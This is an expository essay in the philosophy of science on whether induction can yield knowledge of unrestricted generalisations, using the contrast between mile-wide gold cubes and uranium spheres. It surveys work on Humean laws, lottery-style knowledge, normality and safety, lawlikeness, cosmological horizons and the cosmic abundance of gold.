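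Some Humeans reject all such measures. *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere* (2025) describes their view that until a theory supplies a measure, we have no grounds for calling any contingent feature of a mosaic typical. It also reports Loewer's argument that anti-Humeans are no better placed, because if laws are necessary connections, then for every disorderly mosaic some possible set of laws would produce an equally disorderly world. Lazarovici answers that the existence of laws explains the order in our world, even if nothing explains why we have these laws rather than others. That may be a good reason to believe in laws, but an agent still has to find out which laws hold in places she has not seen.

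### Patterns that nothing explains

In *Induction and the Glue of the World*, Bhogal sets aside arguments about the number of disorderly worlds, because he thinks Humeans can easily reply that these arguments apply to anti-Humeans too. He is a Humean himself, but he thinks it is not enough to say that everyone has the problem of induction. Nobody, Humean or not, can convince a determined sceptic. But a philosopher should also be able to explain, in terms she herself accepts, how inductive knowledge is possible, and Bhogal argues that this is harder for Humeans.

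Bhogal's argument starts from a connection between induction and explanation. If a medical study finds that everyone in a sample who has a certain gene also has anaemia, but you think this is a coincidence, you should not expect the pattern to continue outside the sample. The explanation must also cover the cases being predicted. Bhogal imagines a screen that shows a film for five minutes and then lights up its pixels at random. After two minutes, a viewer who knows this should expect three more minutes of film and then random pixels.

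Humeans can explain many patterns by fitting them into larger ones. If someone has seen 20 black ravens and predicts that the next five will be black, the larger pattern that all ravens are black can explain why all 25 are. But the most general patterns in the mosaic have nothing larger to fit into, and Humeans believe that nothing outside the mosaic explains them. Bhogal concludes that Humeans should not infer, for example, that energy is conserved in all interactions from the fact that it has been conserved in every observed one. He hopes to avoid this conclusion by arguing that the link between induction and explanation fails in this special case, though he admits that this needs a substantial defence.

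For gold cubes, his principle matters more than his conclusion about Humeanism. The principle applies whatever one thinks about laws, and he explicitly extends it to universal generalisations, including the "that's all" clause that rules out further exceptions. If the absence of huge gold cubes from the whole universe would be pure coincidence, nobody should infer it from the cubes on Earth. The inference may be a good one if something explains why gold does not collect into huge cubes and the explanation also covers distant regions. An accidental generalisation can have such an explanation without being a law.

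Dewar and Weatherall (2026), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, go further than Bhogal and reject Humeanism altogether. They point out that universal laws carry over from the whole world to its parts, but the best system for one region may be unrelated to the best system for the whole. They also think that Humeans have a positive reason not to expect regularities to continue, because Humeans believe that nothing in the world produces those regularities. They compare the Humean to someone who knows that successive coin tosses do not affect one another, and who therefore cannot infer from a hundred heads that the coin always lands heads. The comparison has the same weakness as Ismael's array, because people know that separate tosses of a fair coin have independent chances, but a Humean does not believe that independent chances produced the mosaic.

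Dewar and Weatherall's main objection concerns experiments. They imagine a world with three kinds of particle, called rock, paper and scissor. Paper always beats rock when they meet, and scissor always beats paper, but rock and scissor have never met. A physicist named Lucy prepares to bring them together, but the world ends just before she can. She seems to have missed the chance to learn something, but they argue that, on the simplest Humean view, there was nothing to learn, because the mosaic contains no meeting between rock and scissor for a law to summarise.

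Lucy wanted to know what would happen if the particles met. She cannot learn this from the generalisation "whenever rock meets scissor, rock wins", which is true in her world only because rock and scissor never meet. "Whenever rock meets scissor, scissor wins" is true for the same reason. Dewar and Weatherall allow that a Humean could have credences about the best summary of the actual mosaic and update them on evidence, but they object that such credences are not about what would happen if somebody intervened. This is a serious objection to Humean laws, but it does not affect the generalisation about gold cubes, which covers only actual gold cubes.

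### Learning what things can do

Having rejected the Humean picture, Ismael treats the success of science as a clue to what the world is like. She starts with different priors. An agent should expect no correlations unless there are connections, and then investigate. A child does something similar with a new toy, pressing the buttons to find out which ones do anything.

These priors could respond quickly to evidence. Suppose an agent is almost certain that the mosaic is unconnected, and so treats whether each piece of copper conducts electricity as a separate coin toss. She gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that copper always conducts because of some connection. She then tests forty pieces, and all of them conduct. This result was certain under the connection hypothesis, but had a probability of 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, under the coin-toss hypothesis. The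 odds are now about a million to one in favour of a connection.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to base premise (5) on Ismael's argument. An agent who suspects that the world is an unconnected mosaic, but allows even a small chance of connections, will soon find that her evidence strongly favours them. The sceptic would therefore have to rule out connections from the start, which a sceptic is in no position to do.

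But the forty pieces of copper, like the examined gold cubes, all come from the agent's own region, and they fit the hypothesis that copper conducts only there as well as the hypothesis that it conducts everywhere. Bhogal describes a similar objection that Helen Beebee raised to David Armstrong's attempt to justify induction. Armstrong said that the best explanation of an observed regularity is a permanent necessary connection. Beebee replied that a sceptic could accept a connection that has held only until now. An agent who believes in necessary connections must therefore still choose priors, though a permanent connection is arguably the simpler hypothesis.

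Ismael's account of science suggests how an agent might choose. She says that scientists take systems apart to find the components, study the limited range of ways each one can behave, and then work out how the components will behave in new combinations. They do not think of themselves as summarising a mosaic. An engineer can predict how a new aeroplane will fly without having seen one like it, because she knows how its materials and the air behave. Scientists extend their conclusions to other parts of the universe by assuming that things there consist of the same components, though evidence could overturn this assumption.

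This is a better basis for claims about distant places than a count of instances, because one assumption about components supports predictions about many different things, and each prediction can fail. But the assumption is itself a generalisation about places that nobody has examined, and Ismael accepts that nothing guarantees it. Dewar and Weatherall make a similar assumption, which they call modal exchangeability, that the regularities in different regions are all expressions of one system. They think people can learn that this is true by inferring that it holds everywhere from the fact that it has held in every region people have been able to compare. A sceptic who rejects every inference from examined to unexamined regions will reject this inductive inference too, but Ismael's argument gives no reason to reject it unless the mosaic is unconnected.

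Even if the assumption is true, it does not settle the question about gold. If agents know how the components of uranium behave everywhere, they can infer that no sphere of enriched uranium is a mile wide. But the laws allow gold atoms to form a cube two miles wide. Ismael's method shows what the components of things can do, whereas the truth of "every gold cube is less than a mile wide" depends on how gold atoms are actually arranged. To know that it is true, an agent would also need evidence about how much gold the universe contains and what could have gathered it together.

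## Whether strong inductive evidence can amount to knowledge

Suppose it is true that gold never collects into mile-wide cubes, and an agent has good evidence that makes this very probable for her. She may still not know it, just as a ticket holder may not know that she will lose a large lottery. *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (Norton, 2026) discusses Peter Unger's example of a well-shuffled deck with a billion white cards and one card of another colour. Unger was inclined to say that a man who bets on the top card being white cannot really know that he has won until he sees the card. If such a high probability is not enough for knowledge, it is hard to see how observing any number of small gold cubes could be enough.

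### A thousand coins

Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne, in *Knowing Against the Odds*, describe a case in which it is harder to deny knowledge. Someone lays out a thousand fair coins in a row and flips them in order, stopping as soon as one lands heads. You know these rules. In fact the second coin will land heads, so he will never reach most of the coins. Before he starts, you seem to know that he will not reach coin 1,000, because that would take 999 tails in a row. But the following claims cannot all be true:

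- You know that he will not reach coin 1,000.
- If you know that he will not reach a certain coin, you know that the coin before it will not land tails.
- If you know that a certain coin will not land tails, you know that he will not reach it.
- You do not know that he will not reach coin 1.

The argument starts from your knowledge that he will not reach coin 1,000. He would reach it if he flipped coin 999 and it landed tails, so you know that coin 999 will not land tails. If knowing this requires knowing that he will not reach coin 999, you know that too. Repeating these two steps shows that you know he will not reach coin 998, then coin 997, and eventually coin 1. But he is about to flip coin 1, so you cannot know that he will not reach it.

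Dorr and colleagues consider someone who flips fair coins in turn until one lands heads. They conclude that you can know a coin will not land tails without knowing that he will not reach it. There must be a first coin that you know he will not reach. Suppose it is coin 31. Then you know coin 30 will not land tails, because if it did he would go on to coin 31. Yet you also know coin 30 is fair and, for all you know, he will flip it. This sounds wrong, but the chance that he reaches coin 30 and it lands tails is only 1/2³⁰, about one in a billion. So you can accept their conclusion and still hold that nobody can rule out an outcome she knows has a substantial chance of happening.

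One could instead deny that you know he will not reach coin 1,000. The drawback is that similar reasoning would stop you from knowing in autumn that a leaf on a maple tree will be gone by February, even though the tree sheds all its leaves every winter. Suppose you know that if the leaf is on the tree at the start of any given hour, it will probably still be there at the end. If you cannot rule out tails on a coin he might flip, then you also cannot rule out that the leaf will survive an hour it might begin on the tree. Repeating this step for each hour, you can never rule out that the leaf will still be there in February. Even in February, you would not know it was gone unless you had since looked at the tree or heard about it.

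Settling for justified belief does not avoid the problem, because the same argument works for justified belief. Dorr and colleagues argue that a sceptic about the future has difficulty even in knowing the chances, for example that the leaf will very probably fall. If you keep flipping a double-headed coin, there should be a first flip after which you know that it is not fair. Before that flip, the coin was fair for all you knew. If you can never rule out either result of a flip that may be fair, then for all you knew the coin was fair and about to land heads. It would be odd if you could then learn that it was not fair by seeing it land heads.

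They do not think that truth and a high chance are enough for knowledge. If the first 999 coins all land tails and coin 1,000 lands heads, then it was true all along, and extremely probable, that coin 1,000 would not land tails. But they deny that you could have known this, because it would have been false if just one flip had gone differently.

### What the agent would have to know in advance

With the coins, you know how the process works and want to know what it will produce, but an agent who wants to learn a generalisation often has to find out what the process is. Bacon investigates this using the thousand emeralds that the agent can list but has not yet seen, each of which is either green or blue. For all she knows, a law makes them all the same colour, or their colours vary at random. In fact it is a law that emeralds are green. She examines a hundred, and they are all green.

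Bacon thinks that an agent who has seen enough green emeralds can know that the law holds, but two plausible ideas together imply that she cannot. The first, drawn from lotteries, is that before looking she cannot rule out any particular sequence of random colours, including a hundred greens. The second is that seeing a hundred green emeralds cannot rule out a possibility in which those hundred are green. So if, before looking, she could not rule out that all hundred were green by chance, without a law requiring it, she still cannot rule this out after looking.

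Anyone who believes in inductive knowledge must therefore reject one of these ideas. On what Bacon calls the prior knowledge theory, the agent knew before looking that the hundred emeralds would not all be green by fluke. On the bonus knowledge theory, she did not know this, but she learns more from her observations than the colours of the emeralds she has examined.

If the bonus knowledge theory is true, a bookmaker seems able to exploit the agent. For $2, he sells her a bet that pays a fortune if the hundred emeralds are all green by fluke. For all she knows, this is possible, so she should buy the bet if the prize is large enough. If the emeralds are not all green, she loses her $2. If they are, she concludes that their all being green is a law and the bet is therefore worthless, so she sells it back to him for $1. He makes a profit either way and can know this in advance.

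The prior knowledge theory has a different problem. Suppose that seeing any hundred green emeralds would be enough for her to know the law. Then for every set of a hundred, she knows before looking that they are not all green unless there is a law. By combining what she knows about each set, she can conclude that without a law, fewer than a hundred of the thousand emeralds are green. So before seeing any emeralds, she knows that if there is no law, more than 90% of them are blue. This is absurd, since random colours would make about half of them blue. Bacon avoids the problem by denying that every set of a hundred would be enough.

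### Sensitivity and safety

To show that it can matter which emeralds someone examines, Bacon imagines that aliens once vaporised every non-green mineral crystal in New Mexico. Two geologists who have not heard about the aliens, one in California and one in New Mexico, each examine a hundred local emeralds and find them all green. The Californian can learn that it is a law that all emeralds are green, but the New Mexican cannot, because the emeralds in New Mexico would have been green even if there were no such law.

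One explanation is that the New Mexican's belief is not sensitive. A belief is sensitive if the agent would not have held it by the same method had it been false. Robert Nozick included such a condition in his theory of knowledge. The Californian's belief is sensitive because without the law she would probably have found some blue emeralds.

The belief that every gold cube is less than a mile wide does badly by this standard. If there had been a mile-wide gold cube, it would probably have been somewhere nobody has looked. The agent would then have seen the same small cubes and still believed the generalisation.

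But sensitivity would also rule out much of our knowledge of the future. If the maple leaf had stayed on the tree until February, you would still have believed in October that it would fall. Anyone who accepts that people know such things has to reject sensitivity as a general condition on knowledge.

Many philosophers prefer to require safety: the belief could not easily have been false. Norton quotes Duncan Pritchard's version, on which an agent who knows a claim is one who, in most nearby possible worlds (those that differ little from the actual one), believes it only when it is true. Your belief about the leaf is safe if it would take something very unusual to keep the leaf on the tree. The lottery is different, because a slight change in the draw would be enough for a losing ticket to win. The flipper, however, would reach coin 1,000 only after a very long run of tails.

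Bacon uses a related idea in a model of how the agent learns the law. He assumes that without the law, the emeralds would have had a particular arrangement of colours, s. Before looking, the agent cannot rule out any possibility in which a law holds, or any lawless possibility that differs from s in the colours of at most ten emeralds. She can rule out every other lawless possibility.

She then examines a hundred emeralds and finds them all green. Suppose that 48 of them would have been blue without the law. Any lawless possibility in which all hundred are green differs from s in at least 48 places, so she could already rule it out, and she can now know that the law holds. But if only eight would have been blue, a lawless possibility in which all hundred are green may differ from s in only eight places, so she cannot know that the law holds. If every arrangement is equally common among the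 worlds with a law, only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of those worlds are ones where ten or fewer of the hundred would have been blue without the law. On average, about 22 green emeralds would be enough for her to know that the law holds.

The model has strange consequences. The agent cannot see what colour an emerald would have been without the law, so she cannot tell when she has examined enough. She may also be in a position to know things that she seems to have no way of finding out. If exactly ten of the emeralds she has examined would have been blue, the only lawless possibility left matches s for all the others. She is then in a position to know what colour each remaining emerald is if there is no law. Bacon admits that such knowledge is puzzling but argues that anyone who accepts prior knowledge must allow something like it.

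### Ruling out abnormal situations

In *Epistemology Normalized*, Goodman and Salow (2022) base inductive knowledge on how normal different situations are. In their main example, Bjorn steps on a cheap digital scale, which reads 175.4 pounds. He could get this reading whether he weighed 175 pounds or 250, but a situation is less normal the further the reading is from his real weight. Roughly, he knows he is not in a situation if it is sufficiently less normal than his actual one. So if the scale is nearly right, he knows he does not weigh 250 pounds.

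They prefer normality to a simple version of safety because closeness works in both directions. If a world where the scale is right is not close to one where it is 75 pounds out, then the second is not close to the first either. Simple safety would therefore imply that a 250-pound man whose scale reads 175.4 knows that the reading is wrong. Normality does not imply this, because the situation where the scale is right is more normal than his own, and he can only rule out less normal situations.

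In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow define normality in terms of probability. They start with a question. A situation is more normal the more probable its answer to the question is, given the evidence. Let τ be the total probability of all the answers that are no more probable than that one. Situation w is sufficiently more normal than situation v if

1 − τ(v)/τ(w) ≥ t,

where t is a threshold such as 0.99.

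Suppose a coin is drawn from the bag containing one fair coin and one double-headed coin, and the question is which coin it is and exactly how a hundred flips will land. At the start, the double-headed coin has a probability of 1/2, and each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences from the fair coin has a probability of 1/2¹⁰¹. Because the fair sequences are equally probable, τ is 1/2 for each, which is too high for the agent to rule any of them out. After n heads in a row, τ for each remaining fair sequence is 1/(2ⁿ + 1). If t is 0.99, seven heads are enough for her to know that the coin is double-headed. With Goodman and Salow's stricter threshold of 0.99999999, she needs 27 heads.

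We can do the same calculation for the proportion of gold cubes that are small, again using the mixed prior, which gives the generalisation an initial probability of 0.01. We assume for now that the examined cubes are like a random draw from all gold cubes. After 1,000 small cubes, the probability that the generalisation is false is 0.09, so with t at 0.99 she does not yet know that it is true. But she can rule out the lower proportions, and so knows that more than 99.7% of gold cubes are small. After 9,800 small cubes, the probability that the generalisation is false falls to 0.01. If the generalisation is true, she then knows it, even if there are infinitely many gold cubes that she will never see.

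Goodman and Salow's account also explains why people hesitate about lotteries. If the question is which ticket will win, all the answers are equally probable, so a ticket holder cannot know that hers will lose. If the question is only whether her ticket will win, she can know that it will lose, provided that it will in fact lose. Goodman and Salow conclude that what counts as knowledge depends on which question is at issue in the context.

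This flexibility creates a problem, because if the question is simply whether a claim is true, then truth and high probability are enough for knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time could then know what time it is, which most philosophers deny. Goodman and Salow acknowledge that such cases may be a reason to think that no context supplies this kind of question, but they leave open how context determines the question.

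Which of Bacon's two theories fits a case can also depend on the question the agent asks. If she asks the detailed question about the coin, she gets bonus knowledge, because she could not rule out a fair coin landing heads a hundred times until she saw the hundred heads. If she asks only whether the coin is fair and how many heads there will be, that outcome is abnormal enough for her to rule it out from the start.

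Bacon, following Roger White, also objects to bonus knowledge because the evidence makes the fluke, a fair coin landing heads every time, more probable. Seeing a hundred heads nearly doubles its probability, from 1/2¹⁰¹ to about 1/2¹⁰⁰. It seems odd that the agent could rule the fluke out only after it had become more probable. Goodman and Salow accept this consequence. On their account, whether she can rule it out depends on how it compares with the other possibilities. At first it is as normal as any other sequence from a fair coin. Once she has seen a hundred heads, the only alternative is the double-headed coin, which is vastly more probable.

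Martin Smith understands normality differently, counting a situation as abnormal if it would require a special explanation. On his view, a fair coin landing heads a hundred times in a row does not require one, because this sequence is no less likely than any other. The agent would therefore not be justified in believing that the coin is double-headed. Smith likewise accepts that someone winning a lottery fifty years in a row would not justify believing that it was rigged. Goodman and Salow call this unacceptably sceptical, because scientists discover laws in much the same way as the agent learns about the coin.

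### Whether knowledge requires truth

On all these theories, an agent can know only what is true. Norton (2025) argues in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* that we should drop this requirement. He holds that we can learn contingent truths, those that could have been otherwise, only by induction from experience, and that even the best inductive support leaves some possibility of error. We can therefore establish that a scientific result has very strong support, but never be certain that it is true.

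Norton thinks any useful definition of knowledge must let us say which results of our best science are knowledge. He would therefore either count strong inductive support as knowledge or stop treating knowledge as a central concept. He illustrates the problem with a story about a ruler who builds a Library of Truth and has a guard turn away any work whose truth is not assured. A year later the shelves are empty, while the scholars have secretly filled another library with the best-supported science.

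One reply is that an agent can know something without being able to establish that she knows it. Dorr and colleagues mention the example of someone looking at a barn. Fake barns nearby might prevent her from knowing that it is a barn, but if there are none, she does not also need to know that there are none. Similarly, knowledge could require that a generalisation be true without requiring the agent to check that it is. Norton agrees that if knowledge requires truth, people can know things without knowing that they know them, but he sees no use for a requirement that nobody can check.

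People can check fallibly whether a universal generalisation is true. Strong evidence that all emeralds are green is also strong evidence that the belief that they are all green is true. An agent with this evidence can reasonably say that she knows they are all green, and withdraw the claim if she later finds a blue one.

Dropping the requirement that what is known be true also gives odd results in lotteries. Before the draw, the holder of the winning ticket has as much reason as everyone else to think that hers will lose. If strong support were enough for knowledge, she would know that her ticket will lose, even though it goes on to win. Norton points out that strong support for each ticket's losing is not support for all of them losing, since we have evidence that one will win. This avoids the contradiction, but it does not explain how the winner could have known something false.

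### A counterexample far from the sample

For a defender of safety, what matters is how easily there could have been a huge gold cube, and how far away it would be does not matter in itself. If nothing anywhere comes close to producing such a cube, the belief that there are none is safe, and an agent who formed it reliably may know that it is true without being able to prove that it is safe.

The number of places where a huge cube could form matters. Suppose there are a trillion such places, each with an independent chance of one in a trillion of producing a huge cube. The chance that none of them does is only about 37%. If none does, the generalisation is true, but it would have been false if things had gone differently in one of those places. A belief about a single place could therefore be safe even if the belief about all of them is not. Unrestricted generalisations are harder to know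 than restricted ones because the number of places they cover has no known limit.

Bacon's model of the emeralds is less helpful, because it explains how an agent learns a law, and the generalisation about gold is not a law. Bacon thinks that if emeralds had random colours and all happened to be green, an agent who had seen a hundred of them could not know even that the next one was green. But the sizes of gold cubes need not be random in this way. If something other than a law makes huge cubes very unlikely everywhere, the generalisation may still be knowable.

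On the probabilistic version of Goodman and Salow's account, the main obstacle to knowing the generalisation is the local hypotheses, on which gold cubes are small around here but not everywhere, because observing nearby cubes gives no evidence against them. If t is 0.99 and the local hypotheses' combined prior probability is at least 1/99 of the generalisation's, no number of nearby cubes is enough for knowledge. If it is only 1/1024 of the generalisation's, enough nearby cubes can give knowledge when t is 0.99, but not when t is 0.99999999.

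If the agent did find strong evidence that gold elsewhere is like the gold she has examined, she could have knowledge in Norton's sense even if there were a huge gold cube in some distant galaxy.

A sceptic therefore cannot show that the agent lacks knowledge just by pointing out that a distant cube would have made no difference to what she has seen. That argument assumes that knowledge requires sensitivity, a requirement that would also prevent people from knowing that leaves will fall. To deny that her belief is safe, the sceptic needs a reason to think that a huge cube could easily have formed somewhere. Using the probabilistic account against her requires defending a substantial prior probability for the hypothesis that gold cubes elsewhere are different.

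## Why gold differs from uranium, and how far observation reaches

To know that there is no mile-wide gold cube, an agent has to find out what the universe happens to contain. Laboratory experiments are almost enough to establish a similar claim about uranium.

The best-known form of the comparison comes from Bas van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry*. He believes that no solid sphere of gold is a mile wide and that no solid sphere of uranium-235 is either, but he would count only the claim about uranium as a possible law. Both claims have the same grammar and cover the whole universe, so neither wording nor generality can explain why only one is lawlike. Van Fraassen credits Hans Reichenbach and Carl Hempel with earlier versions, and David Lewis told him that philosophers at UCLA, where Reichenbach had taught, were discussing such pairs in the 1960s. Reichenbach's example was a gold cube, and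 Marc Lange's *Laws, Scientific* also uses one. In an earlier article, Lange (1999) used gold objects of any shape.

Hempel's example is the generalisation that every body of pure gold has a mass of less than 100,000 kilograms. This may well be true, but the United States government owns about 8,100 tonnes of gold and could make it false by melting 100 tonnes into a single lump, whereas nobody could make a lump of uranium-235 that large.

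### What small samples show

A uranium-235 nucleus that absorbs a neutron usually splits and releases two or three more neutrons. In a small lump, most of these escape through the surface before they hit another nucleus. Volume grows faster than surface area, so a smaller share escapes from a larger lump. At the critical mass, which is about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere about 17 centimetres wide, each split causes one more on average. Above that mass, the reaction grows until the heat blows the metal apart. A sphere a mile wide would have about 800 billion times the critical mass.

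Using samples far too small to explode, physicists can measure how many neutrons a splitting nucleus releases and how far a neutron travels before it hits another nucleus. They can then calculate the critical size. The evidence that no uranium sphere is a mile wide comes from these measurements and this calculation, so someone could have it without ever having seen a uranium sphere.

Small samples of gold reveal no such limit. A gold cube with mile-long edges could float in space intact. Its own gravity would produce a pressure at its centre of only about half the air pressure at sea level, far too little to deform the metal.

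### Lawlike generalisations and their instances

Nelson Goodman drew a stronger conclusion from contrasts of this kind. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature*, he claims that an instance can confirm a general statement only if the statement is lawlike, meaning it would be a law if it were true. If he is right, small gold cubes give no support to the claim that every gold cube is small.

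In Fred Dretske's counterexample, someone flips a fair coin ten times, and the first nine flips land heads. The probability that all ten land heads has risen from 1/1024 to 1/2, although nobody would call this generalisation a law. Goodman's defenders reply that the nine flips raised the probability only by removing nine of the ten chances for the generalisation to fail, as with the gold cubes under the coin-toss prior. They read Goodman as claiming that instances of an accidental generalisation do not support predictions about unexamined cases.

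Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter give an example that this reply doesn't answer. You ask fifty of the hundred men in a room whether they are third sons, and all fifty say yes. You should now be more confident that the next man is a third son, perhaps because you suspect that somebody invited only third sons, but it is not a law that the men in this room are third sons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the right background beliefs can make almost any generalisation confirmable.

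They can also prevent confirmation. In an example from *Laws, Scientific*, you believe it would be mere coincidence if every US president elected in a year ending in 0 had died in office. Then learning that Warren Harding, elected in 1920, died in office should not make you more confident that the president elected in 1840 did. But if one sample of a chemical melts at 383 degrees, that is evidence that every other sample does too. Lange connects this difference with natural kinds, groups such as electrons or emeralds whose members belong together in nature. Gold objects form a natural kind but gold cubes do not, so a single gold cube can show at what temperature the others melt but not how big they are.

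In *Enumerative Induction and Lawlikeness*, Spohn (2005) uses a formal theory of degrees of belief to defend a connection between instances and laws. He proves that each scheme on which positive instances confirm a generalisation corresponds to a unique mixture of hypotheses about possible laws. The mixed prior has a similar structure, since it spreads the agent's credence over hypotheses about the proportion of gold cubes that are small. But a hypothesis can have this role without being a law of physics, as the hypothesis about the guest list does for the third sons.

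### Inferring a law first

Dretske and David Armstrong explain how a law could help an agent reason beyond her sample. She observes some instances, infers a law as the best explanation of them, and then deduces from the law what the unexamined cases are like. Dretske thinks a bare generalisation could not replace the law, because "every F is G" already includes the instances it would have to explain.

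Dretske (1977), in *Laws of Nature*, uses diamonds to illustrate his view that laws are relations between properties. It is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. If kimberlite, a type of rock, yielded all diamonds and nothing else, everything mined from it would also have that index, but that alone would not make it a law. The distinction matters when predicting how a laboratory-made diamond will refract light, because the correct prediction follows from its being a diamond, not from where people have found diamonds so far.

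An agent can reason through a law in this way about uranium spheres but not about gold cubes, because no law limits the size of gold objects.

Charles Sanders Peirce had argued even earlier that regularity alone was not enough. At Harvard in 1903 he held up a stone and asked his audience how they knew that it would fall if he let go. He thought they could know this only if something real in nature was responsible for the regularity. He also imagined a man who has wound his watch every day for months. Peirce said that we can expect the man to continue if something makes him do it, but that his record gives us no reason to expect this if it has happened by chance.

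Van Fraassen objects that Peirce uses "by chance" in two different senses, for a regularity that has no deeper reason behind it and for one that is no more likely to continue than to stop. Someone can consistently believe that all bodies keep their velocities unless something acts on them, and that this is simply how things are. Someone could likewise expect there to be no huge gold cubes without believing in a law against them. Van Fraassen's reply shows that this expectation would be coherent, but the person would still need evidence for it.

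### The law is unrestricted too

Nuclear physics is itself a set of generalisations about every nucleus at every place and time, but physicists have experimented only on nuclei in or near the solar system. A sceptic can ask how anyone knows that distant uranium behaves the same way. A law also entails the corresponding generalisation, so it cannot be more probable than that generalisation. An agent who argues through a law may therefore seem to be supporting a doubtful claim with an even more doubtful one.

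An agent can still test the law's predictions about reactors, bombs and ores without going near a large sphere. Each successful prediction supports the law and, through it, the claim about spheres.

None of this proves that the law holds everywhere. Dretske concedes in a footnote that no finite set of observations can conclusively verify a statement of unlimited scope, but he calls this a "rather trivial limitation". Earman and Roberts (2005), in *Contact with the Nomic*, similarly reject the demand that evidence rule out or count against every alternative to a theory. If that demand were legitimate, no one could justifiably infer anything that their evidence does not entail.

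Earman and Roberts do think that laws raise a special difficulty, which is how to distinguish the theory that a regularity is a law from the theory that it is true everywhere but is not a law. Their example is Maxwell's four equations of electromagnetism. The two that describe how the fields change entail that if the other two are true at one time, they are true at all times. One physicist might count all four as laws, while another might count only the two about change and treat the other two as facts about how the world started. Earman and Roberts argue that if finite observations could not in principle detect the facts that settle this dispute, no evidence could favour either physicist. They conclude that anyone who believes in laws and wants to know what they are should accept that facts detectable in this way determine the laws.

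An agent who only wants to know about uranium spheres need not settle that dispute, because no uranium sphere is a mile wide whether L is a law or merely true everywhere. She should worry more that L is true around here and false elsewhere, and she can test some versions of that hypothesis. In 1972 French scientists discovered that a uranium deposit at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained natural chain reactions about two billion years ago. The isotopes left in the rock show that nuclei absorbed neutrons then much as they do now. Light that left distant gas clouds as long as ten billion years ago shows that atoms there absorbed almost the same pattern of wavelengths as atoms on Earth do.

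Some Humeans hold that part of being a law is being learnable. Hicks (2017), in *Dynamic Humeanism*, develops a theory on which laws are regularities and one of their primary features is that people can discover them empirically. Callender (2023), in *Humean Laws of Nature*, describes what people need from laws. They see only parts of the world, so they need laws that apply to parts as well as wholes. They know little about the distant past, so it helps if the present state of a system is enough to predict its future. Their measurements are imprecise, so small errors must not ruin the predictions; engineers, for example, can send a rover to Mars without knowing its exact weight.

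The laws that physicists have found mostly have these features. Callender finds this suspiciously convenient if laws are just the simplest and strongest summary of everything that happens, since an ideal observer who could see everything would not need these features. They are to be expected if laws have to be usable by limited observers. But Hicks's approach does not by itself guarantee that a pattern in the observed part of the world continues elsewhere. A pattern that fails in some distant region is not a true regularity, however easy it was to discover. Accessibility therefore explains why agents can learn such laws from samples if the laws exist, but leaves open whether they do.

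### Beyond the horizon

Some places are too far away for any evidence from them to have reached Earth. The universe has been expanding for about 13.8 billion years, and an observer's particle horizon is the limit of the region from which light could have reached her in that time. Because space expanded while the light was travelling, the most distant matter inside the horizon is now about 46 billion light years away. If the expansion continues to accelerate as current models predict, light leaving a galaxy more than roughly 17 billion light years away today will never reach Earth. Observers here can still see many such galaxies as they were long ago, but they would never see a gold cube built in one of them now.

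General relativity describes the universe as a spacetime, a four-dimensional geometry that contains every event. In 1977 David Malament, following Clark Glymour, studied spacetimes that no observer could tell apart because everything in her past would look the same in both. J. B. Manchak proved in "Can We Know the Global Structure of Spacetime?" (2009) that if no event in a spacetime has the whole of that spacetime in its past, there is another spacetime with a different overall structure that contains an exact copy of the past of every observer in the first. The second spacetime also satisfies all the same local conditions, such as Einstein's equations, which depend only on what each small neighbourhood is like.

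The proof joins copies of the original spacetime in a chain. It starts with a sequence of events whose pasts together cover the original. Each copy keeps one of these pasts intact and is cut elsewhere so that it can be joined to the next. Every observer in the original then has a counterpart in some copy with exactly the same past. The exception is an event with all of spacetime in its past. Such an event would also be in its own past, so it could occur only in a universe that allows time travel.

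The theorem assumes that observers know the exact geometry of their whole past, which is more than any real agent knows. It also counts every spacetime that meets the local conditions as possible, including those that no known process would produce, and assigns none of them a probability.

Constructing a new spacetime from copies of the original threatens knowledge of the overall shape of spacetime more than knowledge about gold. The copies contain only what the original contains, so if the original has no mile-wide gold cube, the new spacetime need not have one either.

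In "Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes" (2011), John Norton points out that these results show only that nobody can deduce the rest of spacetime from the observed part. Induction might still favour one continuation over another, and most cosmologists would surely prefer the original spacetime to a chain of spliced copies. But Norton calls such inferences "opaque", because it is hard to see what makes them good. When Marie Curie generalised about radium chloride, mineralogists already knew how crystalline substances behave, but nobody has other universes to study to learn how spacetimes usually continue. The inference about gold is less opaque, because physicists know a good deal about where gold comes from and what happens to it.

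### How much gold there is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the scarcity of gold might explain why there are no gold spheres more than 1,000 miles wide. This would not make their absence a law, because the scarcity would depend on how the universe started. Van Fraassen similarly explains the absence of his smaller spheres by saying that the Earth, and perhaps every planet, has too little gold.

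A calculation shows that these explanations are wrong. A gold cube with mile-long edges would have a volume of about 4.17 billion cubic metres. At gold's density of about 19,300 kilograms per cubic metre, its mass would be about 8 × 10¹³ kilograms. The table compares this mass with three quantities of gold.

| Gold | Approximate mass | Number of mile-wide cubes |
|---|---|---|
| All the gold people have ever mined | 2.2 × 10⁸ kg | 0.000003 |
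| All the gold in the Earth | 10¹⁸ kg | 12,000 |
| Gold from one neutron-star merger, at three Earth masses | 1.8 × 10²⁵ kg | 220 billion |

People have mined about 220,000 tonnes of gold, enough for a cube only about 22 metres wide. But geochemists estimate that gold makes up about 0.16 parts per million of the Earth's mass, nearly all of it in the core, so van Fraassen was wrong about our own planet. Collisions between neutron stars, the dense remains of exploded stars, produce much more. The lowest estimates for the collision that astronomers observed in August 2017 are a few Earth masses of gold. Three Earth masses would make about 400 of the encyclopedia's 1,000-mile spheres.

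A better explanation is that gold is spread out. A merger throws out its gold in a hot cloud, mixed with many other elements and moving at a tenth of the speed of light or more. The cloud mixes with the surrounding gas, some of which later forms stars and planets. Inside a young planet, molten iron carries most of the gold down to the core. Water in the crust concentrates a little of the rest into veins. None of these processes separates out billions of tonnes of nearly pure gold or shapes it into a cube.

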